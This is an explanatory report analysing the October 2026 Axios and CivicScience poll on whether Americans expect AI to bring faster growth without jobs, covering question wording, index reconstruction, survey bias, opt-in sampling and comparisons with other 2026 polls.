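# The October 2026 Axios poll on AI, economic growth and jobs

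## What did the poll ask, and what did Americans answer?

In October 2026 the American news website Axios and the polling company CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults in the United States about artificial intelligence (AI). More of them thought that AI would speed up economic growth than thought it would not. People who doubted that AI would create more jobs outnumbered those who believed it would, and by a much wider margin. Axios published the results on 30 October as the first reading of a monthly score, the AI Sentiment Index, under the headline "Americans expect a jobless AI boom".

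A jobless boom is economic growth with little or no net gain in the number of jobs. Unemployment need not be high in such a boom, because if few new people are looking for work, employers can stop adding staff and the unemployment rate will barely move. About a year before the poll, "AI boom for stocks, not jobs" (Axios, 2025) described a similar situation in the US, with low unemployment but stalled job creation.

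Two official statistics help economists tell whether a jobless boom is under way. Payroll employment is the number of jobs on payrolls, which the US government estimates by surveying employers each month. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and if it rises quickly enough, an economy can produce more with the same number of workers. The Axios poll instead measures what people expect, and people can be wrong about the economy.

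### The index and its makers

Most Axios articles are under 300 words, many of them in bullet points. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) introduced the index in that format. It has one chart and a single sentence on how CivicScience collected the answers, so it leaves out much of what a reader would want to know about the poll.

CivicScience, which conducted the poll, sells advertising as well as research. In an April 2026 press release, it calls itself an "advertising and analytics company" and says it collects more than a million survey responses a day (CivicScience, 2026). John Dick founded the company and runs it. CivicScience already had experience measuring economic opinion through the Economic Sentiment Index, which it produces with a partner called Penta. The index measures what US adults expect of the economy and how they feel about making major purchases.

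CivicScience collected the October answers online between 1 and 26 October from people aged 18 and over. In describing its methods generally, the company says it places short polls on the websites of hundreds of publishers, where readers answer them without pay. This produces an opt-in sample, made up of people who chose to take part. For a probability sample, a pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so that each person's chance of selection is known. Pollsters commonly weight their results, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Berkowitz does not mention whether CivicScience weighted the October answers.

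The index has six measures. Respondents judged AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and economic growth, and said whether they supported AI development and new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The overall score therefore combines forecasts and preferences. Someone who expects AI to make the country richer may still not want a data center nearby, and that objection lowers the score even though it has little to do with growth or jobs.

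### The October scores

The index was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, which Berkowitz reads as broad negativity about AI. For the separate measures he uses net sentiment, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative answers. Net sentiment was +10 on faster economic growth and -30.4 on creating more jobs. Growth was the only one of the six measures with more positive answers than negative ones.

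Berkowitz's text has no figures for quality of life, society, AI development or data centers. Only growth had a positive score, so these four must have scored zero or below. A score just under zero would mean the two camps were almost equal in size, while a score near the one for jobs would mean critics far outnumbered supporters.

Berkowitz uses "net sentiment" for both the overall index and the scores on single questions, but the two are on different scales. Net sentiment on one question can run from -100, if everyone answers negatively, to +100, if everyone answers positively. The index runs from 0 to 100, so 41.8 is a low score. A reader who compared it directly with the +10 for growth would mistake it for a strongly positive one. Berkowitz does not explain how CivicScience combines six sets of answers into one number.

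He also gives no percentages for positive, neutral and negative answers, and many different splits could produce the same net score. If every respondent had taken a side, +10 would mean 55% positive and 45% negative. The more people were neutral or unsure, the lower both percentages would be, but they would still be 10 points apart. The table shows the splits for three possible shares of neutral answers. These splits are calculated from the net score and do not come from Axios or CivicScience.

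| If this share was neutral or unsure | Faster growth: positive / negative | More jobs: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% / 45% | 34.8% / 65.2% |
| 20% | 45% / 35% | 24.8% / 55.2% |
| 40% | 35% / 25% | 14.8% / 45.2% |

Respondents who expected faster growth were a majority only if fewer than 10% were neutral or unsure on that question. Those who answered negatively on jobs were a majority only if fewer than about 30% were neutral or unsure. Both conditions hold if the poll offered no neutral option, but the answer options are not public either. "Americans expect" in the headline may therefore describe the larger of two groups rather than most of the country. However the answers divided, at most about 35% of respondents gave the positive answer on jobs.

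Berkowitz interprets the gap between the two scores as a difference between what people think AI will do "collectively" and what it will do to them "individually". The measures do not support this very well, because none of the six he lists is about the respondent's own work. Whether AI will create more jobs is a question about the whole economy, just as growth is, and a person whose own job is secure can still answer no.

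He also suggests that feeling about AI may be so negative because the AI boom has been criticized as jobless, a criticism for which he links to a November 2025 report from the accounting firm KPMG. This could be true, but people could also dislike AI for other reasons and judge its effect on jobs accordingly. We can't tell from the poll, because its six questions were about effects and support, and none were about reasons.

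### The wording of the jobs question

The description accompanying Axios's chart includes the full growth statement, "AI will lead to faster economic growth". For jobs, Berkowitz quotes only the words "create more jobs". He does not specify what "more" is compared with, and there are at least two possibilities.

One version is that AI will create additional jobs, whatever happens to existing ones. The other is that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. Someone who expects AI to create one million jobs and eliminate two million should agree with the first and reject the second. How pessimistic a score of -30.4 is therefore depends on the wording. On the first version, people who answered negatively doubt that AI will create additional jobs at all. On the second, they may expect many new jobs but at least as many losses.

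Two Russian news outlets give the second version. The business news agency PRIME covered the poll within three hours of Axios's article. According to ПРАЙМ's *Американцы считают, что ИИ уничтожит рабочие места* (2026), respondents judged whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Sputnik's Chinese-language service described the question in the same way later that day, in 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *民调：美国人认为AI将拉动经济增长，但会减少就业岗位* (2026). The two reports are weak confirmation because both outlets belong to the state media group Rossiya Segodnya, so the second may simply repeat the first, and neither cites a questionnaire. The words "than it destroyed" could come from Axios's chart, or a journalist could have added them to make sense of a shortened phrase.

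Both outlets' headlines also overstate the result. PRIME's headline means "Americans believe that AI will destroy jobs", and Sputnik's states that they believe AI will reduce jobs. A respondent who rejects the statement that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates may expect a net loss, or may expect gains and losses to cancel out.

Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) includes the full question. In July 2025, Marist asked 1,542 American adults which of two statements came closer to their view: that AI "will create more jobs than it eliminates", or that it will eliminate more jobs than it creates. Anyone who chose the second statement explicitly endorsed a net loss of jobs. CivicScience plausibly used similar wording, given how PRIME described the question, but this can't be confirmed without the questionnaire.

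### What else Axios left out

ПРАЙМ pointed out that Axios gives no margin of error. A margin of error estimates how far chance is likely to move a random sample's result from the true figure; it does not cover bias in who answers. Marist, for example, reported that 67% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, with a margin of 2.7 points. If chance were the only source of error, the true share would probably lie between 64.3% and 69.7%. A margin of error is harder to apply to volunteers on websites, because they weren't chosen at random. Even so, Axios printed the jobs score to a tenth of a point without indicating how far off it might be.

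Results by age or party are also missing, although CivicScience may well have the data to produce them. It keeps a history of each person's answers, which it uses to choose later questions and to show people how they compare with others like them. It also combines answers from several polls into a profile of each anonymous respondent. The sample of more than 7,300 people was large enough to compare younger and older adults, or Democrats and Republicans.

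It is also unclear how many people answered each question, because Berkowitz gives only the total of 7,300. CivicScience's description of its methods says that its polls present five questions per session, some of which are there to engage respondents or fill in their profiles. The index needs six answers. If CivicScience gathered the October data in its usual way, nobody could have answered all six questions in one session, and the total might count everyone who answered at least one of them.

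He compares the poll only with a survey of young adults. He writes that the grim outlook on jobs matches an August survey by Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab, in which more than a quarter of respondents said that they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), the original report, is more careful. It found that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 *believe* that they or someone they know lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, and it adds that research suggests the true share of job losses is smaller. One dismissed worker can also have dozens of acquaintances, so the share of people who lost a job could be far below 27%. The August result is similarly gloomy, but it concerns job losses that people think have already happened, whereas the October question was about what AI will do.

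Axios planned to release the index on the first Friday of every month starting in December, so the second reading was due on 4 December 2026. Only the October reading is available. Berkowitz writes that sentiment about AI "continues to run so negative", and other surveys may support this, but one reading of the index cannot show whether opinion was changing.

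## Do the answers show that people expect a jobless boom?

The answers are compatible with people expecting a jobless boom, but they do not show that people expect one. Someone who expects a jobless boom believes both that AI will speed up economic growth and that it will not add jobs. Axios published a separate score for each belief. The scores show that respondents were more hopeful about growth than about jobs, but not how many held both beliefs. That number could be anything from almost nobody to just over half of the sample.

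### Rebuilding the index

Berkowitz gives the overall index and two of its six components. If CivicScience used a simple formula, these figures are enough to estimate the average of the other four. The formula below is inferred from the published numbers, not from a description by CivicScience.

Suppose CivicScience averages the six net scores and gives each the same weight. The average lies somewhere between -100 and +100. Adding 100 and dividing by two puts it on the index's scale from 0 to 100:

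index = (100 + average net sentiment) / 2

An index of 50 then means that positive and negative answers balance. October's index of 41.8 implies an average net score of -16.4, so the six net scores add up to -98.4. Growth (+10) and jobs (-30.4) add up to -20.4, which leaves -78 for quality of life, society, AI development and data centers, an average of -19.5 each.

The evidence for equal weights comes from CivicScience's older Economic Sentiment Index. Penta publishes all five of that index's components along with the headline number. In Penta's *Economic sentiment rises ahead of the December Fed meeting* (2025), the components were 27.5 for finding a new job, 50.9 for personal finances, 23.3 for making a major purchase, 33.9 for the US economy and 24.3 for buying a home. Their plain average is 31.98, and the published index was 32.0.

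The average also matches the index two weeks later in Penta's *Economic sentiment decreases as 2025 comes to a close* (2025), at 31.38 and 31.4. In Penta's *Economic sentiment continues its decline ahead of the September FOMC meeting*, both are 30.1. The two also match in CivicScience's *Economic sentiment dips as positive economic news fails to lift outlook* (30.62 and 30.6) and in a CivicScience post about a slight recovery from a 13-year low (28.94 and 28.9). These articles also report how much each component changed since the previous reading, so four more readings can be calculated, and equal weights fit those too.

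The older index is less helpful for understanding the conversion from net scores, because Penta's components are already on a scale from 0 to 100, but similar conversions are common. Brookings' *The paradox between the macroeconomy and household sentiment* explains that the University of Michigan adds 100 to a net balance in its consumer sentiment index, so that 100 is neutral. Halving the result would give the formula above. Gallup leaves its Economic Confidence Index on a scale from -100 to +100.

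CivicScience could have used another method. It might average the percentages of positive answers and ignore the rest. If 20% of respondents were neutral on every question, that would put the other four net scores at about +10.5 on average, which conflicts with Axios's report that growth was the only component with more positive than negative answers. Or CivicScience might drop neutral answers first, which would put the other four at about -14.6 with the same 20% neutral. If nobody was neutral, all three methods give -19.5. The four component scores would settle the question, since they should add up to about -78 under the simple formula.

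If the estimate is right, the jobs question does little to explain the low index. Without it, the other five scores would average -13.6 and the index would be 43.2, only 1.4 points higher, so respondents were clearly negative about more than jobs. Worries about work could still have influenced some of the other answers, because a person who expects mass layoffs may well think AI will be bad for society.

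### How many people could hold both beliefs

If no respondent was neutral, 55% expected faster growth and 65.2% doubted that AI would create more jobs. These add up to 120.2%, so at least 20.2% of respondents must be in both groups. The overlap can be at most 55%, the size of the smaller group.

Neutral answers lower both limits on the overlap. If 20% were neutral on each question, then 45% would have expected growth and 55.2% would have doubted job creation. Those shares add up to 100.2%, so as few as 0.2% of respondents could hold both views.

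| If this share was neutral or unsure on each question | Smallest share that could hold both beliefs | Largest share that could hold both beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.2% | 55% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 45% |
| 40% | 0% | 35% |

The lower half of each range seems more likely to deserve attention than the upper half, because most people who expect AI to create more jobs probably expect faster growth as well. Extra jobs usually mean extra output. If all of them expect faster growth, and nobody was neutral, then 34.8% of respondents were optimistic about both growth and jobs, 20.2% expected a jobless boom, and the largest group, 45%, was pessimistic about both.

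Under the same assumption, the jobless-boom group could be at most 20.2% even if some people were neutral, as long as equally many were neutral on each question. The assumption is too strict, because a few people surely expect AI to create jobs without speeding up growth, and each percentage point of them could add a point to the estimate. But the group could reach 55% only if everyone who expected more jobs rejected faster growth, which is hard to believe. I think a minority expected a jobless boom, perhaps around one in five.

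CivicScience may be able to replace this guesswork with a count. In describing its Economic Sentiment Index, the company advertises "large-scale cross-tabulation", which means breaking down the answers to one question by the answers to another. Doing this for everyone who answered both the growth and jobs questions would show how many people held both beliefs.

### What a negative answer on jobs means

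Axios's headline fits both people who expect AI to destroy jobs and those who expect no net change. Polls that offer "no change" as an answer suggest how large the second group is. Bentley University and Gallup asked Americans how AI would affect the number of US jobs over the next decade. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs and 6% expected more. This leaves roughly 15% who expected neither or gave no answer. If CivicScience's respondents held similar views, most of those who answered negatively expected job losses.

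AI's effect on the economy is also different from the overall state of the economy. Someone could agree that AI will lead to faster growth and still expect a recession, if they think the recession would be worse without AI. Someone else could expect AI to eliminate office jobs while hospitals and builders add more jobs than that, so that total employment rises. Both could give the pair of answers that Axios describes as a jobless boom, though neither expects one.

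The growth statement in Axios's chart has no time frame either, so a respondent might have judged growth over the next two years and jobs over the next twenty.

### "Collectively" and "individually"

Berkowitz's contrast between collective and individual effects makes some sense, because growth is a total that nobody experiences directly, while each job loss happens to a particular person. But respondents' views on jobs in general are a poor guide to what they expect for themselves.

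In CivicScience's own data, people are more confident about their personal finances than about the US economy. In September 2026, Penta put confidence in personal finances at 50.1 and confidence in the economy at 26.9, and the gap was at least 17 points in each of the five readings above. If people think about AI in the same way, they will be less gloomy about their own work than about work in the country as a whole, which is the opposite of Berkowitz's interpretation. The pattern has limits, since confidence in finding a new job was only 26.7 in the September reading.

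### How the wording could move the scores

The description of Axios's chart calls the six items "statements". If CivicScience asked people to agree or disagree with them, the format probably raised the positive scores, because some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content (acquiescence bias).

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a classic experiment in which two comparable groups read opposite statements about crime. In one group, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. In the other, only 43.2% disagreed with the statement that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Without a bias towards agreeing, the two percentages should have been about equal.

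The effect is still common in online surveys. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts wrote two opposite versions of 53 questions and gave them to people in the United States and China. On 52 of the questions, a belief looked more widespread when people could express it by agreeing rather than disagreeing. In one case, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed with the statement that they don't have to.

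The size of the bias depends on who answers. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of this work on two online survey platforms. The average gap between the two versions was 11.7 points on the platform that Hill and Roberts had used, close to the 14.7 points in the original data. On a higher-quality panel it was 4.9 points. They attribute the difference to inattentive and fraudulent respondents.

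We can use these gaps to roughly test Axios's scores. Hill and Roberts take the midpoint between the two versions as the best estimate of what people believe, so half of the gap is bias in the level of agreement. Net sentiment changes by twice as much as the level of agreement, because a person who switches from disagreeing to agreeing adds a positive answer and removes a negative one. Net sentiment on an agree/disagree statement is therefore too high by about the whole gap.

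| Size of the bias | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | -30.4 |
| As on the higher-quality panel (4.9 points) | +5.1 | -35.3 |
| As in the repeat on the original platform (11.7 points) | -1.7 | -42.1 |
| As in the original data (14.7 points) | -4.7 | -45.1 |

The headline's claim about growth is less secure than its claim about jobs. Correcting for a bias within the range that Cruz and colleagues measured could turn the growth score, the only positive component, negative, and would make the jobs score still more pessimistic. The gap between the two scores would stay at 40.4 points in every row, because the bias raises both equally.

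The table applies only if CivicScience used an agree/disagree format, which Axios does not confirm. The bias could also be smaller for questions about AI than in these experiments. Cruz and colleagues tested political claims, including false ones, and people may be more likely to agree when they have no idea whether a claim is true.

Offering a middle answer also changes results. Kalton and Schuman review one series of experiments in which an explicit middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points, and another in which it raised the share by 15 to 49 points. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that when an Economist/YouGov poll asked about AI's effect on the US economy, 24% chose the middle answer, that it would be equally positive and negative.

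Adding a neutral option can move a net score closer to zero even if it draws the same share of answers from each side. For example, if a fifth of each side had chosen a neutral answer on the jobs question with 34.8% positive and 65.2% negative answers, the split would have been 27.8% to 52.2%. Net sentiment would have been -24.3 instead of -30.4, without any change in opinion. Some of the experiments found this kind of even shift, but in two others the balance between the sides also changed, so there is no standard correction.

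Surveys can also collect answers from people who have no opinion. Kalton and Schuman describe a survey about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. Even so, 30% of respondents gave an opinion, compared with 10% or fewer when the question included a "no opinion" option. Forecasting AI's effect on economic growth is difficult even for economists, and some of the October answers may be guesses by people who would have preferred not to answer.

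### A question that would test the headline

Asking people whether they agree that AI will speed up growth without creating jobs would combine two claims in one question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against this because the answers are hard to interpret. A person who disagreed might doubt the growth, or might expect plenty of new jobs. The question would also invite acquiescence bias. Pew recommends asking people to choose between alternatives instead, with no more than four or five choices.

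Mentioning growth and jobs together could also produce different answers from asking about each alone. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%. In the same way, some people who readily accept that AI will speed up growth might reconsider when the question reminds them of jobs. A direct test should therefore describe whole outcomes and let people choose between them:

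*Compared with a future without AI, what do you think AI will do to the US economy over the next ten years?*

- *Make it grow faster, with more jobs overall*
- *Make it grow faster, with about the same number of jobs*
- *Make it grow faster, with fewer jobs*
- *Not make it grow faster*
- *Not sure*

Online respondents tend to favor answers near the top of a list, so half of them should see the four outcomes in reverse order. The share who expect AI to bring growth without new jobs would be the total who chose faster growth with either the same number of jobs or fewer jobs.

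## How well does the sample represent Americans?

The sample is probably good enough to support the result on jobs, but not to settle whether more Americans expect faster growth than don't. CivicScience's respondents are volunteers who came across a poll online, and its standard weighting adjusts only for age and gender. The volunteers may think differently about AI from other Americans of the same age and gender, and collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't correct for that difference.

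### How CivicScience collects answers

CivicScience doesn't charge publishers to carry its polls, according to its *Methodology*. In return for the space, publishers get polls that keep visitors engaged and information they can use to sell advertising.

CivicScience usually starts a poll with a question about news or popular culture to catch the visitor's interest. One or two "value questions" about brands, public figures or current topics follow, and then a profile question about a trait such as age or gender. CivicScience's *Backstop questions* (2025) gives this order. The company uses only value and profile questions for analysis, so the AI questions were probably value questions. Visitors can continue past the usual five questions for as long as they like, and after each poll they can see how other people answered.

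CivicScience doesn't know visitors' names, so it recognizes them by a random identifier stored in a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser. This lets it add new answers to their profiles when they return. Many browsers now block such cookies, and CivicScience's *Identifying respondents* (2025) explains that the company's backup identifier works on only one website at a time. Someone who answers polls on two websites can therefore count as two people. This matters little for a sample of 7,300, since CivicScience claims more than 120 million respondents and few of them would be included twice by chance.

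The last step is to weight the results, which CivicScience strongly encourages its clients to do (*Introduction to weighting*, 2025). For a poll of all US adults, it offers a scheme based on age and gender. If women aged 18 to 24 were 6% of adults but only 3% of respondents, each of their answers would count twice. The scheme needs at least ten responses in each combination of age and gender (CivicScience, *Choosing and applying weighting schemes*, 2025), so in a small poll ten young women could represent all the young women in the country.

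CivicScience also has more complex schemes that include traits such as race or political affiliation. It is unknown which scheme, if any, it used for the AI index. If it used the one based on age and gender, the sample could have the right number of young women but far too many college graduates among them.

CivicScience calls its methods scientifically valid and lists several outside assessments. One is *Assessing the Validity of CivicScience Data* by Joel Rubinson, president of the consulting firm Rubinson Partners. CivicScience does not say who paid for it. Most of the academic papers on the list use CivicScience's data to study other topics, such as shopping or partisan identity. A sample that doesn't match the country can still reveal a lot about how partisans feel after an election, so these papers are weak evidence that the AI percentages are right.

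### Did the same people answer all six questions?

It is unclear how many of the 7,300 respondents answered all six AI questions. An ordinary session usually has five questions, and only one or two are value questions, so a visitor would need at least three sessions, or one much longer session, to answer all six. Most respondents might therefore have answered only some of them.

But CivicScience has another format that would show all six statements about AI to the same person. CivicScience's *Glossary* describes "star questions", which contain several smaller questions with the same answer options. The six statements would fit this format because they share a scale from "agree" to "disagree". If CivicScience used it, that would also explain why Axios gives a single number of respondents for the whole index.

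If different people responded to the two statements, part of the 40.4-point gap between growth and jobs could come from differences between the groups, not only from how people judged the statements. That part should be small, because CivicScience spreads its questions across each day's visitors and both groups would have come from the same websites. Having different respondents would be a bigger problem for counting how many people expect a jobless boom, since that count needs both answers from the same person.

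### How probability panels differ

CivicScience surveys people who come across its polls, whereas Pew Research Center chooses whom to ask. Pew picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and sends letters inviting people to join its panel. Nobody can sign up on their own. Panel members can answer online or by phone, so people who avoid online surveys can take part.

Ipsos, a large polling company, also selects samples from a probability panel, KnowledgePanel. It typically weights the panel by gender, age, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income. CivicScience's standard weighting scheme omits the last four.

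Random selection can also produce an unrepresentative sample, because many people ignore the letters and those who reply may differ from those who don't. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, then the center's vice president of methods, says some probability polls in recent elections were "way off" because of poor weighting. But random selection gives pollsters a sound starting point for corrections because they know each person's chance of being selected, whereas they don't know how likely each volunteer was to take part.

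ABC News excludes self-selected samples under its polling standards, so the AI Sentiment Index would not qualify. The standards also list selection bias as a source of error separate from chance, so having many respondents isn't enough to make a sample representative.

### What tests of opt-in samples have found

Researchers can test a sample by comparing its answers with benchmarks, which are figures already known from very good surveys or official records. Pew Research Center (2018) did this for online opt-in samples, using 24 benchmarks. Before weighting, the samples missed the benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and the best weighting reduced this to about 6 points. The choice of traits to weight by mattered more than the statistical method, which is a reason to doubt a scheme that uses only two traits.

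For comparison, Ipsos (2026) cites a 2023 study in which KnowledgePanel differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 points on average. The figures give a rough idea of how large errors can be, but they don't show exactly how much better a probability panel is, because Ipsos is describing its own product and the two studies used different benchmarks.

Some errors are much larger. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The result made international news, but Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains that it was "almost certainly wrong". When Pew Research Center asked its own panel, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed.

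The likely cause was "bogus respondents", people who rush through a survey to collect a reward without trying to answer truthfully. They distort estimates of rare beliefs the most, because when almost nobody holds a belief, careless answers can only make it look more common. Doubt about AI and jobs is not rare, so careless answers could make it look either more or less common than it is.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) measured bogus responses in a survey of 11,114 adults that Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. It used four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, and 18% of respondents answered yes to at least one. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.

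Across 13 questions, an answer was on average 7 points more popular when it was listed first than when it was listed last. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this effect to 3 points.

An opt-in poll can match a known result by luck and still be wrong on other questions. Mercer's full sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 presidential election, which was exactly right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. When Mercer removed the people who had failed the trap questions, Harris led by 3 points. Screening by a commercial service gave her a 6-point lead. The sample had too many Harris supporters among its honest respondents, but the bogus respondents mostly claimed to have voted for Trump, so the two errors had nearly canceled out.

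### Answers written by AI

People can now also use AI to fill in surveys. In Mercer's survey, about 1% of the answers to an open-ended question appeared to come from AI. He counted only those in an easily recognizable style, so there may have been more. AI systems had also become much better at imitating people by the time the AI index began, almost two years after his survey.

In Kennedy's example, someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. On Pew Research Center's panel, where members take fewer than two surveys a month and receive $11 on average for each, the same person could make about $22.

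Fraud may have produced a false finding in at least one widely reported survey. The 2024 survey suggested that church attendance was rising in Britain, and its publishers later withdrew it. In *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, Meneses treats the case as a warning about bogus respondents and AI-assisted fraud.

### The case for CivicScience

Most of this evidence comes from surveys that pay respondents. CivicScience doesn't, which removes the main incentive for large-scale fraud, since someone who runs fake accounts to earn money has no reason to use them on an unpaid newspaper quiz. Mercer's figure of 18% is therefore probably too high for CivicScience, though unpaid respondents can still click carelessly and someone could use bots to influence the results.

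CivicScience's way of mixing questions also helps. Visitors choose to take a poll, but they usually start with a question on another topic and reach the value questions later. People with strong views on AI are therefore less likely to be overrepresented than if CivicScience had advertised a survey about AI.

Kennedy says that opt-in polls can give results similar to probability polls when they measure the opinion of all adults on a topic such as the president's performance. They do worse on rare behaviors and on young adults. The AI index's October scores cover all adults and common opinions, so they should be more reliable than a breakdown by age would be.

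Repeated readings could be useful even if each one is somewhat wrong. If the sample always made the index 5 points too low, a rise from 41.8 to 45 would still show that sentiment had improved by 3.2 points, because both readings would contain the same error. CivicScience describes the main goal of its older Economic Sentiment Index as measuring movements in sentiment.

This only works if the method and the mix of respondents stay the same. The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment survey switched from phone to web in 2024, and the average respondent became noticeably less optimistic, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The AI index could shift in a similar way if a few large publishers joined or left CivicScience's network.

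### Could chance explain the results?

Chance can't explain the gap between growth and jobs. For a random sample, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of respondents. With 7,300 respondents, this is about 1.1 percentage points. CivicScience's sample isn't random, so the formula doesn't give its true error, but it does show how little of that error would come from chance.

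The margin of error on a net score is about twice the margin on a single percentage. If nobody was neutral, it would be about 2.3 points for growth and 2.2 for jobs. The margin on the gap between the two net scores would then be at most 4.5 points, about a ninth of the gap itself.

Even if CivicScience split its respondents among the questions, chance alone would not explain the +10 growth score or the gap. In the extreme case, where each person answered only one question, each question would have about 1,217 respondents. The margin of error would then be about 5.6 points on the growth score and 7.7 points on the gap. The growth score would still exceed its margin, and the gap would far exceed its own. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat, but they would have to be about 1.8 times as wide before chance could explain the growth score. Even then, the margin on the gap would be only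 about 14 points.

### How much bias would it take?

Bias is a more serious threat to the growth score than to the jobs score. Moving 5% of all respondents from the positive to the negative side would bring the growth score from +10 to zero, while 15.2% would have to move from negative to positive to bring the jobs score from -30.4 to zero.

The table shows how each result would change if the October poll had errors as large as those Pew Research Center and Ipsos report, in the direction that weakens the result. The figures are calculated as if nobody was neutral, so an error of one point in the positive share changes the net score by two.

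| Error in the share of positive answers | Growth score after correction | Jobs score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points (average for Ipsos's panel) | +3.4 | -23.8 |
| 6 points (opt-in samples with the best weighting) | -2 | -18.4 |
| 8.4 points (opt-in samples without weighting) | -6.8 | -13.6 |

An ordinary error for an opt-in sample could therefore turn the growth score negative. The error could just as well be in the other direction, which would put the true growth score above +10. The jobs score stays clearly negative in every row. An error of 15.2 points is possible, since the Holocaust poll was off by 17. But that poll measured a rare belief among young adults, the kind of result opt-in samples get wrong most often.

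We can also ask what sort of people would have to be overrepresented. If a sample has too many members of some group, the resulting bias is

bias = (group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (difference in opinion between the group and everyone else)

Suppose people who follow business news are 40% of adults but 60% of CivicScience's respondents. An imbalance like this is plausible for polls on publishers' websites, and weighting by age and gender might not correct it. A 25-point difference in opinion between these people and everyone else would then bias the result by 5 points. For example, if 65% of business news followers and 40% of everyone else expected faster growth, the poll would show 55% expecting it when the true figure was 50%.

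If Americans were evenly split on jobs, business news followers and everyone else would have to differ by 76 points to produce the poll's result, with 4.4% of followers and 80.4% of everyone else expecting AI to create more jobs. It's hard to think of any common trait that divides Americans so sharply on AI.

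## Do other polls find the same?

Other polls support the result on jobs but not the one on growth. In five national surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, people who thought AI would be bad for jobs outnumbered those who thought it would be good by 35 to 73 percentage points. All five margins are wider than the 30.4 points in the Axios poll. The closest match to the growth question is one about AI's effect on "the economy". Two of the five pollsters asked it, and both got more negative than positive answers.

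### Jobs

In a May 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 79% expected fewer US jobs within ten years (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and 6% expected more (Semafor). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that when Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years, 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone poll, 70% of respondents expected job opportunities to decrease and 7% expected them to increase. The poll set no time frame for the change.

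Two other pollsters asked whether AI's effect would be good or bad, not whether the number of jobs would rise or fall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked people in its surveys to judge AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fox News asked registered voters whether AI helps or hurts US job creation, and 56% chose "hurts" while 21% chose "helps" (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026).

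| Survey | Sample | Dates in 2026 | Time frame | Good for jobs / bad for jobs | Net sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley University | 3,270 adults | 4–11 May | 10 years | 6% / 79% | -73 |
| McClain and Park for Pew | 3,488 adults | 22–28 June | 20 years | 5% / 71% | -66 |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | 19–23 March | None | 7% / 70% | -63 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults | 16 June–19 July | 10 years | 12% / 58% | -46.5 |
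| Balara for Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | 17–20 April | None | 21% / 56% | -35 |
| Axios and CivicScience | Over 7,300 adults | 1–26 October | Unknown | Not published | -30.4 |

Pew's and Gallup's results are even closer than they look in the table. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14% did. Among the rest, about 83% expected fewer jobs and 6% more, which is close to Gallup's 79% and 6%. Asking about 20 years instead of 10 seems to have made little difference.

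Pew and Quinnipiac also confirm what Gallup's figures suggested, that most people who doubt AI will create more jobs expect losses rather than no change. In Pew's survey, 71% expected fewer jobs and 10% expected little difference, so 88% of these two groups combined expected losses. In Quinnipiac's survey, the equivalent share was 80%. The Russian headlines saying that Americans expect AI to destroy jobs went beyond what Axios had published, but they describe American opinion fairly well.

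Quinnipiac University's (2026) question differs slightly from the other two about numbers because it is about "the number of job opportunities for people". Opportunities can decrease without layoffs if employers stop hiring, so someone who expects a jobless boom could easily choose "decrease".

### Why the Axios score is less negative

CivicScience's respondents were either more hopeful about jobs than other samples or much more likely to give a neutral answer. If only 6% of them had expected more jobs, as in Gallup's survey, a net score of -30.4 would mean that 36.4% answered negatively and 57.6% were neutral or unsure. Only 24% of Pew's respondents fell into its two middle categories. A split close to the one in the Fox News poll is more plausible. If 21% of CivicScience's respondents had answered positively, 51.4% would have answered negatively and 27.6% would have been neutral.

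The Fox News question also resembles Axios's most closely, because it is about job creation. If CivicScience's statement mentioned only the jobs AI creates, not those it eliminates, this alone could explain why its score is closer to Fox's than to Gallup's or Pew's.

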